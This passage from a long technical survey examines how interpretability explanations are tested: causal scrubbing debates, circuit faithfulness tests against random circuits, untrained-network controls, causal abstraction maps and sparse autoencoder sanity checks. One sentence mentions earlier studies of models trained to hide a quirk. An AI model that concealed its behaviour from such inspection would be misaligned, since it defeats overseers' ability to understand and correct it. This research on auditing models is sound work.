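When causal scrubbing appeared, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, welcomed it but worried that "it sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". Shlegeris instead came to doubt the explanations, and a few months after publication he commented under *Causal Scrubbing* that he had been wrong to think he understood the scores. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but he thought explanations with lower scores might be either good enough for use in AI safety or too incomplete to be useful.

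Shlegeris was less tentative in a later review of the work. He called its core contribution "negative results about interpretability", which he said had led the team to abandon the subject. In his view, explanations look bad under causal scrubbing because they are unimpressive, and nobody has produced a very faithful one for anything beyond a toy model. A commenter replied that the method had been useful on several tiny models and that an account of modular arithmetic had held up well. These examples support the test by showing that a good explanation can pass, but they don't address Shlegeris's doubts about larger models.

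Nanda and Shlegeris returned to the subject in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). One of Nanda's critics denied that induction heads exist, in the sense of heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. Nanda thought these heads showed that models contain far more structure than they might have, though he did not claim that the heads do only induction.

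Nanda also suggested that some of the lost performance might come from clumsy ablations, such as ones that disturb LayerNorm or break up heads that normally cancel each other out. A critic saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation itself might be wrong in an important way. The induction experiments give both views some support. The three heads that attend to copies of a token are an example of clumsy ablation, but the explanation also left out longer matches and parroting.

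The critics wanted explanations to account for about 99% of a large model's performance. They estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would perform about as well as GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could leave out whatever made GPT-4 more capable, including anything dangerous. Nanda found this argument compelling, but he thought the important differences might be concentrated in a few places. The 99% isn't comparable with the induction scores, because their baseline is a model that lacks only working induction heads.

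In the comments, John Wentworth agreed that high precision matters but argued that it doesn't require a complete mechanism. He said that finding a few variables that almost fully determine some others would already be progress. Rohin Shah replied that circuit researchers already aim for this, and that the difficulty is reaching 99% with a small set of components, even for one piece of behaviour. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and saw the field as one useful tool among many.

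### Judging an explanation by its use

Shlegeris proposed that researchers use scores to search for explanations but judge the explanations they find by a practical task. They might use an explanation to construct inputs that make the model fail, or to tell apart two mechanisms in the model. He compared this to training a language model to predict web text and then judging it by whether it writes plausible text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also suggest constructing such inputs, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that their score is linked to success at practical tasks. Another proposal, from the 2023 dialogue, is to choose a task that a small model does badly, add an explanation derived from a large model to the small one, and see whether it gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance.

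A practical test avoids some of the arguments about percentages, but it also needs a baseline, because success at a task is evidence for an explanation only if people without the explanation do worse. For instance, someone who had never seen the indirect-object circuit might have thought of the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to cause errors.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, made this comparison for three interpretability tools. An AI agent searched for odd behaviour in other models and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the agent tested Google's Gemma-3-27B on a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the agent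 renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

The researchers then gave a second AI model, the predictor, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was either an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features.

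The table shows AUROC results for 1,294 edits. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores an edit that matters higher than one that doesn't.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

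No tool improved on the transcript. More queries didn't help, and neither did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools changed the predictors' answers but didn't reliably improve them. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

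The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made the causal link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a quirk, where they could pick up concepts that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In a summary of the study, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, though they note that most of the behaviours they tested were fairly simple.

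The experiment did not test circuits. The researchers barred predictors from intervening on the model, since activation patching could approximate the edit whose effect they had to predict. Circuit researchers rely on such interventions, so the result is little evidence of whether their explanations are correct. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough to support causal claims, and that finding the causal link may require access to weights or circuits. Researchers could test a circuit explanation in a similar way by developing it on other prompts and giving the predictor only the written description. The explanation would then have to improve on the roughly 0.81 that a strong model scores by reading the transcript.

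## Six published circuits compared with random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits score on the same test. Shi and colleagues therefore ran statistical tests on six circuits from earlier research and compared them with random ones. The two circuits from compiled models, whose algorithms are known exactly, met every strict criterion. The four from trained models beat random circuits that held a large share of the model's edges, but none met all the strict criteria.

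One of the compiled circuits reverses a list, and the other computes the share of "x" in a string. Two more circuits come from GPT-2 small. They are the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for greater-than comparisons. For example, the model should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The last two come from small transformers without MLP layers. One is an induction circuit, and the other predicts the next variable name in a docstring, the written description inside a Python function. If the function takes "load", "size" and "files", and the docstring has covered the first two, the model should predict "files".

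### Three strict tests

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers reject only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal in some respect. A circuit passes if the test does not reject this hypothesis.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

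| P(circuit beats model) − 0.5 | < 0.1

which allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time. The test ignores the size of each win. A circuit that was worse by a negligible amount on every prompt would fail, and one that was much too strong on half the prompts and much too weak on the rest would pass.

For the independence test, the researchers ablate the circuit and record how well its complement, the rest of the model, does on each prompt. The null hypothesis is that these scores are statistically independent of the full model's scores. The researchers measure the dependence between the two sets of scores, then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times to see how often chance alone produces at least as much dependence. A complement that could still do the task would pass the test if it did equally well on every prompt, because its scores would not vary with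 the full model's.

The minimality test looks for edges that the circuit doesn't need. The effect of an edge e is the average over prompts of

| score of the circuit − score of the circuit without e |

To decide how large an effect has to be, Shi and colleagues add to the circuit a random path from input to output, remove one of the new edges, and measure the change. They assume that the added path is irrelevant, so these changes show the effect of removing an irrelevant edge. They did this 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit and 1,000 times for each of the others. The null hypothesis for each edge of the original circuit is that its effect is larger than that of 90% of these random edges. If they can reject this for even one edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested, the circuit fails.

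| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, list reversal | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Compiled, share of "x" | Pass (identical to the model) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
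| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful. The paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists it as failing the test and reports that fewer than half of its edges stand out from the random ones. Random edges have almost no effect in this small model, so an edge can pass while contributing very little. Shi and colleagues found they could remove a few of the circuit's edges without making it less faithful.

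Passing the independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a bad circuit could pass if the test uses too few prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The induction data had only 40 sequences, though each was 300 tokens long.

To find out how much the failures on minimality matter, the researchers removed edges from each circuit, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit stayed equally faithful after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit did so after losing about 20%. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, probably because some of its heads, such as the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely.

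### Drawing random circuits

The two flexible tests reverse the burden of proof, so the researchers need evidence to reject the null hypothesis that the circuit is nothing special. These tests compare the circuit with a reference distribution made up of the results of many random circuits drawn by a fixed procedure.

Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by taking random walks through the model's graph, from the input to the output, and adding every edge on the way until the circuit has the required number of edges. They draw 100 such circuits for each comparison. These circuits are a fairer reference than randomly chosen edges, many of which would not be on a complete path from input to output.

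In the sufficiency test, d is the average squared difference between a circuit's task score and the full model's, so a smaller d is better. The null hypothesis is

P( d(proposed circuit) < d(random circuit) ) < 0.9

The 0.9 is the quantile, the share of random circuits that the proposed one has to beat. The researchers set the significance level at 0.05, so they accepted a 5% risk of passing a circuit that doesn't reach the quantile. A circuit exactly at the 90% mark would beat 95 or more of the 100 random circuits about 6% of the time, so the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96.

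The number of random circuits drawn matters for the same reason. A circuit that beats 90% of random circuits would beat all ten in a sample of ten about 35% of the time, and beating every one becomes significant only after 29 draws. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) applies the same test to circuits made of nodes and also finds that they beat random ones.

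The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The higher percentage doesn't make the first two better, because a large random circuit is more likely to contain all of a small circuit than all of a large one. If, as a rough approximation, a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, it will contain all of a 5-edge circuit 59% of the time, but all of a 100-edge circuit only 0.003% of the time.

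The same calculation shows why a circuit with many useless edges can still pass. If only 50 of the 100 edges are needed, a random circuit will contain those 50 about 0.5% of the time, so the proposed circuit could beat more than 99% of the random ones.

Shi and colleagues made this comparison more carefully. If a circuit is exactly what the model uses, a random circuit should match it only when it contains the whole circuit. They estimated how likely random circuits of each size were to contain the whole circuit and compared this with how often random circuits actually did as well. The induction and docstring circuits had similar results against random circuits but different probabilities of being contained in one. The researchers conclude that the induction circuit is closer to being exactly what the model uses.

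### When ablating everything does less damage

The partial necessity test compares the damage from ablating the proposed circuit with the damage from ablating a random one. When the random circuits came only from the complement, the edges outside the proposed circuit, all four discovered circuits passed, so their edges matter more than those outside. When random circuits of the same size came from the whole model, the docstring circuit failed, possibly because every edge in it is essential. Ablating a random circuit that included a few of these edges would then do about as much damage as ablating the whole docstring circuit.

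The researchers then made the random circuits larger, expecting that ablating them would eventually do more damage than ablating the proposed one. This never happened for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, where even ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the proposed circuit.

This is possible because they used resample ablation, so ablating every edge is equivalent to running the model on the corrupted prompt. In the indirect-object task, the model should then have little preference between "Mary" and "John". If only the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model still receives information from the clean prompt. Some of that information may push towards the wrong name, and later components receive a mixture of activations that neither prompt would produce.

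Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5, the corrupted run has 0, and the model without the circuit has −0.5 (invented figures). The squared distance from the intact model is 12.25 for the corrupted run and 16 for the model without the circuit. The circuit's necessity score would be 114%. Shi and colleagues did not trace the cause in detail, but the effect disappeared with zero ablation, which fits this explanation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough evidence to judge the circuit, especially with resample ablation.

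### Why random circuits usually fail

Beating random circuits shows that not just any set of edges of that size would do as well, but small random circuits almost always fail. Wu and colleagues illustrate why with cuts, which are sets of edges that separate the input from the output in a model's graph. Information about the prompt must cross every cut to reach the output. A random circuit that misses the informative edges at even one cut loses that information, however many useful edges it has elsewhere.

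*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* compares the discovered circuit with random edges in four models, at the size where the circuit first reached 85% faithfulness. The circuit scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random edges. This margin is nearly equal to the circuit's faithfulness score, so the comparison adds little information beyond the score.

Random heads can be as useless as random edges. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns to label items from examples in the prompt. On one kind of label, keeping only a proposed set of 79 heads left the preference for the right answer 0.47 below the intact model's. Keeping a random set of about the same size, drawn from the same layers, left it 0.98 below, which was no better than the 0.95 from keeping no heads at all. When the researchers enlarged their set to 189 heads, it did better than the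 intact model, but a random set still did about as badly as before.

Random circuits don't always score zero, though. Wu and Barez found that they scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice exams, using a bounded score. The bound probably contributes to these positive scores. A random circuit that happens to move an answer towards the clean model's gets a positive score, but one that moves it away gets 0 instead of a negative score, so the average is above 0. A circuit that scores 0.25 on such a test therefore beats random circuits by only about 0.05 to 0.15.

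### Harder comparisons

Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the proposed ones is a stricter control, because heads in some layers matter more than heads in others for almost any task. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) used this control on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text. With each of twelve variants of the selection method, they selected the 100 heads that attend most to the relevant part of an image, and they tested each set in two ways.

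The first test, steering, measured the difference in the probability of the right answer between forcing the heads to attend to the picture showing that answer and forcing them to attend to a wrong one. None of the twelve sets did significantly better than random heads from the same layers. The best scored 0.17, while random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have shown a large success or a large failure.

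The second test measured necessity by blocking all of the heads' attention to the image. Two of the twelve sets did more damage than any of their 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. So comparing with random sets can distinguish real findings from chance in one test and show nothing unusual in another.

Kadir and Sonntag needed so many draws because they were testing twelve sets. If b of R random sets do at least as well as the proposed one, the p-value is

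p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Multiplying by twelve to correct for the number of tests raises it to 0.57, far above 0.05. With 250 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/251, which becomes 0.048 after correction, just below 0.05.

*Inherited Heads* (2026) reports a similar spread in models that process speech. In one model, the steering accuracy of five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer, ranged from 0.8% to 65%. In another, the accuracy of five sets of 34 heads ranged only from 13.3% to 15.8%. Testing one random set on more prompts would not reveal this spread, because most of the uncertainty comes from which heads were drawn.

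Matching by layer can also make a control too strict. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes models with about a billion parameters in which removing any five first-layer heads badly damages performance. A proposed set of first-layer heads may therefore not stand out from random ones even if it does carry out the behaviour. The heads proposed for greater-than comparisons were spread over five later layers, where removing random heads had almost no effect, so testing them against random heads was much more informative.

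Another baseline is a circuit made of the largest weights. These connections might matter for almost any behaviour, so a task-specific circuit should beat them. *MINAR* (2026) uses this baseline on a graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links between them. The network was trained to run standard algorithms, and the baseline circuit is the same for every task because the weights don't change. Attribution methods such as EAP-IG found better circuits on most tasks.

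The baselines closest to a proposed circuit are variants of it, like those in the minimality test. Comparing the circuit with these variants can reveal edges that do nothing, which a comparison with unrelated random circuits can't. For example, the greater-than circuit beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, even though half of its own edges could be removed.

All of these comparisons use averages over prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits each differ most from the full model. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically even on ordinary inputs. A random baseline would not reveal this, because random circuits presumably fail on those inputs too.

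### Baselines in CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT, the software that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, includes such baselines as one of six standard checks. It compares a circuit with random ones of the same size and with the components that have the largest weights. It reports the result separately from the faithfulness score, as two numbers:

ratio = circuit's task measure / baseline's task measure

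z = (circuit's task measure − random average) / standard deviation of the random circuits

Seth and colleagues tested it on six models, with one circuit per model for each of two tasks. The table shows their results for indirect object identification. To compute the patching score, they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted prompt. For the ablation score, they used zeros instead.

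| Model | Patching score | Ablation score | Ratio to random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100% | 70% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 91% | 54% | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 35% | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 24% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 80% | None (random at or below zero) |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 100% | 3.2 |

Gemma's circuit has a perfect patching score, but a random circuit of the same size reached about 83% of its task measure. These circuits are very large. The Llama circuit keeps 371 of 528 components (70%), so a random circuit of the same size will also contain most of the important ones.

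On the greater-than task, the random circuits were at or below zero in all six models, so CircuitKIT gave no ratio. Seth and colleagues call this the strongest separation, but a missing ratio only shows that the two values have different signs. If a circuit's measure is 0.5, a random average of 0.01 gives a ratio of 50, while an average of −0.01 gives none, although the two cases are almost the same. The z-score works properly in both cases.

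The ratio can also make a good result look weak, because it ignores the corrupted baseline. In another experiment, the researchers looked for a refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using harmful requests as clean prompts and harmless ones as corrupted prompts. The circuit had a patching score of 85%, but it was only 1.71 times as good as random circuits and 1.44 times as good as the largest weights, even though both of these baselines scored close to the value for harmless requests, which is 0% on the faithfulness scale.

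This can happen if the measure favours refusal even on harmless requests. Suppose it is 1.3 for harmless requests, 2.4 for harmful ones and 2.24 for the proposed circuit (invented figures). A random circuit at 1.3 recovers none of the gap and the proposed circuit recovers 85% of it, but the ratio of their raw values is only 1.7. Applying the faithfulness formula to both the random and proposed circuits, and reporting both scores, would avoid the problem.

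Seth and colleagues also used random baselines to test whether circuits are useful for changing a model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions, updating only the 30% of components that a circuit method ranked highest. The best result was three percentage points above the result of updating a random 30%, but the average difference over 16 combinations of method and model was almost exactly zero. Updating either the top-ranked or the random 30% preserved the model's general language ability better than updating every component. Without the random comparison, the researchers might have credited the circuits with a benefit that came from freezing 70% of the model.

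Removing components gave a different result. When the researchers removed the 30% of components that one circuit method ranked lowest, the model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy, compared with 51.9% for random removal. With another circuit method, the model kept only 50.2%, slightly worse than random. The best result came from a standard pruning method that doesn't look for circuits.

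## Untrained networks that pass the same tests

The random circuits in the previous section come from a trained model. The untrained-network control instead repeats the analysis on a network with random weights, which has no learned mechanism to find. Untrained networks still pass some common tests. In one experiment, untrained language models scored 100% on a test of whether they implement an algorithm for indirect object identification, a task they cannot do.

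### Saliency maps and probes

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this control to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The researchers randomised the classifier's layers one after another, starting at the output, and checked whether the maps changed. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout under one method. Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on random labels. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than guessing. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two methods fully passed the checks. Adebayo and colleagues liken the failing methods to edge detection, which finds outlines without any trained model.

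Probes have a similar problem. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. It may succeed because the activations contain the property, or because the probe has learned the task itself. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the network and randomised the labels. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe on the result. They then computed

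selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Low selectivity means that researchers can't tell what the probe relied on, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The property may still be present. One probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, so it looked like the least selective probe in the study, although another test there suggested the opposite. A probe can usually identify the word from the network's activations, so it can memorise a random label for each word. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is unlike language because each word always has the same random label. The probe never has to tell the noun "love" from the verb.

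### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is right. Causal abstraction also predicts how a swap should change the answer. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable and making the matching change in the network always give the same answer.

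Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the indirect-object task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Here A is the first name in the prompt and B is the second, unlike in Wang and colleagues' labelling. The order is either ABAB or ABBA, where the last letter is the answer.

1. The base prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The order is ABBA and the answer is "Juana".
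2. The source prompt introduces Anna and Tom, and Anna gives something away. The order is ABAB and the answer is "Tom".
3. In the algorithm, keep the base prompt but take the order from the source prompt. The order is now ABAB, so the answer is the second name in the base prompt, "Kristi".
4. Make the matching swap inside the network and check whether it now prefers "Kristi".

This swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Neither prompt leads to "Kristi" without the swap, so a match is more specific evidence than finding that a circuit preserves the original answer. Guessing between two names gives an IIA of about 50%.

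The network may not store the order of the names in any single neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. They assign some of these numbers to the variable, replace them with their values from the source run, and convert the list back into activations. For example, if a layer has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, whose sum encodes the order, the map can be u = h₁ + h₂ and w = h₁ − h₂, with u assigned to the variable.

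| Run (invented figures) | h₁ | h₂ | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Source prompt | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Base prompt after the swap | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The swap takes u from the source and keeps w from the base. Converting back gives h₁ = (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and h₂ = (6 − 2) / 2 = 2, and the rest of the network then runs on these two values. Copying only one neuron would have given the wrong sum.

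Nobody knows the right map in advance, so the usual method, distributed alignment search, learns it by gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers then measure IIA on swaps held out from training. Because training adjusts the map to maximize these matches, a high IIA may be due partly to the map rather than the network.

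### A map that can match anything

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, so any network can pass this test. The proof relies on five assumptions and covers only swaps that use values real inputs can produce.

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
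- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are mild. For example, they prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. They concede that some language models may be unable to produce every possible answer, though this seems rare in practice.

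The proof treats the map as a lookup table. No two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input, and a flexible enough map can store that identity in each of its new numbers. After a swap, the list combines numbers from two inputs. If no ordinary run produces that combination, the map can convert it back into any unused activation, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. In the example above, it would convert the mixture of the two prompts into an activation that produces "Kristi". The map would then be carrying out the algorithm, with the network only supplying the output.

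The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. A reversible map has no effect on a run without a swap, so a network that gets ordinary prompts wrong will still get them wrong. The experiments, however, scored only runs with a swap, where the map can change the activations, so an untrained network could get a high score.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

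### Perfect scores without training

They tested this on four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The models had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the indirect-object task. The researchers trained each map on a million swaps in the model's middle layer. When they used reversible neural networks as flexible maps, all four language models reached an IIA of 100% before the models themselves had been trained. The two smallest scored lower after training than before, possibly because their activations had become more alike and harder for the map to tell apart.

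The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. Simpler maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Its score was sometimes higher than that accuracy, though, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

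In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they found no map, even a flexible one, that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a flexible map still scored 100% and a linear one scored fairly high. The untrained model's perfect score in the main experiment therefore seems to have depended on names that the map had already seen. This is a good reason to test on new names, and it makes that score weaker evidence against causal abstraction than it first appears.

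Sutter and colleagues also tried networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute

(a and b) or (b and c)

where a, b and c each say whether two vectors are equal. The same answer comes from computing b and (a or c), but the intermediate steps differ. They trained one network to use the first formula and store its intermediate steps in known neurons. A linear map gave an IIA of about 100% for the formula the network used and about 75% for the other. For a network they trained to use the second formula, the figures were about 100% and 65%. With a flexible map, this difference almost vanished for the first network, and both formulas scored 100% for the second. A flexible map can thus hide the right answer even when the network has learned the task.

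Flexible maps did not always succeed. On a related task with small networks, an algorithm that only stores the first input vector stayed at about 50% with every map. The researchers suspect that their map wasn't powerful enough, because the vector's identity seemed to be present in the activations.

Linear maps avoid most of these false matches, but they assume that the network encodes the variable linearly. Networks don't seem to encode everything this way. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism, but allowing any map may turn up mechanisms that don't exist. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. They were inclined to trust the linear map because its results followed the model's accuracy, but they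 could not justify that intuition formally.

Their experiment with separate names suggests a partial solution. If the same flexible map scores well on a trained network and badly on an untrained one, the difference is evidence of something the network learned, whether or not the encoding is linear. The difference still wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses, since two different formulas can both score 100%.

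### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The d's are learned directions and b is a constant. The z's, called latents, are almost all zero on any given token. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept, such as legal terminology. To check this on a large scale, they have a language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it most. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict where the latent is active.

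Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on trained and random models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
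| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random in the same way |
| Embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Learned |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Noise input | Learned | Fresh noise each time a token occurs |

They trained autoencoders on each version and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise version scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier study of one-layer transformers, in which the scores separated trained from random networks.

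In the random versions, each latent tended to respond to one or a handful of tokens, while latents in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it can score as well as one that tracks a legal argument. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, in addition to how well the descriptions predict them.

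### Zero ablation as the 0% point

Researchers also score autoencoders by loss recovered. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much the language model's predictions suffer. The intact model sets 100%, but 0% is the loss when they replace the activations with zeros, not the loss with shuffled labels:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_model)

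Setting the whole residual stream to zero at a layer gives a very easy baseline to beat, because it erases everything the model has computed from the text up to that point. The predictions no longer depend on the text, so they can't be better than the best constant guess, which uses only the overall frequency of each token, and they may be much worse. In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros, so loss recovered is 7.5 / 8.0, or 94%. If the 0% point is instead the loss from simple statistics about neighbouring words, say 5.0, the same reconstruction scores 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%.

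This measure, like a faithfulness score based on logit difference, doesn't work with the untrained control. Heap and colleagues point out that a random model predicts badly whatever happens to its activations, so the percentage is meaningless.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. This tests whether the scores depend on what the autoencoder learned, while the experiment with random transformers tests whether they depend on what the language model learned.

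The first experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. Almost all the directions they found were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

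The researchers then used real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the latents, and a decoder, which holds the directions. In one baseline, they froze the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the decoder. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The table gives some of their results. The rows use different designs and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

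| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of reading a concept from one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

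The last row measures edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. That conclusion is too strong for some of the measures. The closest matches on reconstruction and editing come from the baseline whose decoder directions could still move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points. This limit leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can stay within it and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to its starting point. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen baselines were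 clearly worse at both reconstruction and editing.

The evidence is stronger for the test that reads a concept from one latent, where a frozen decoder did as well as a learned one. This test picks the best latent for each concept from 73,728 candidates, and some will probably match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

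### What a random network still contains

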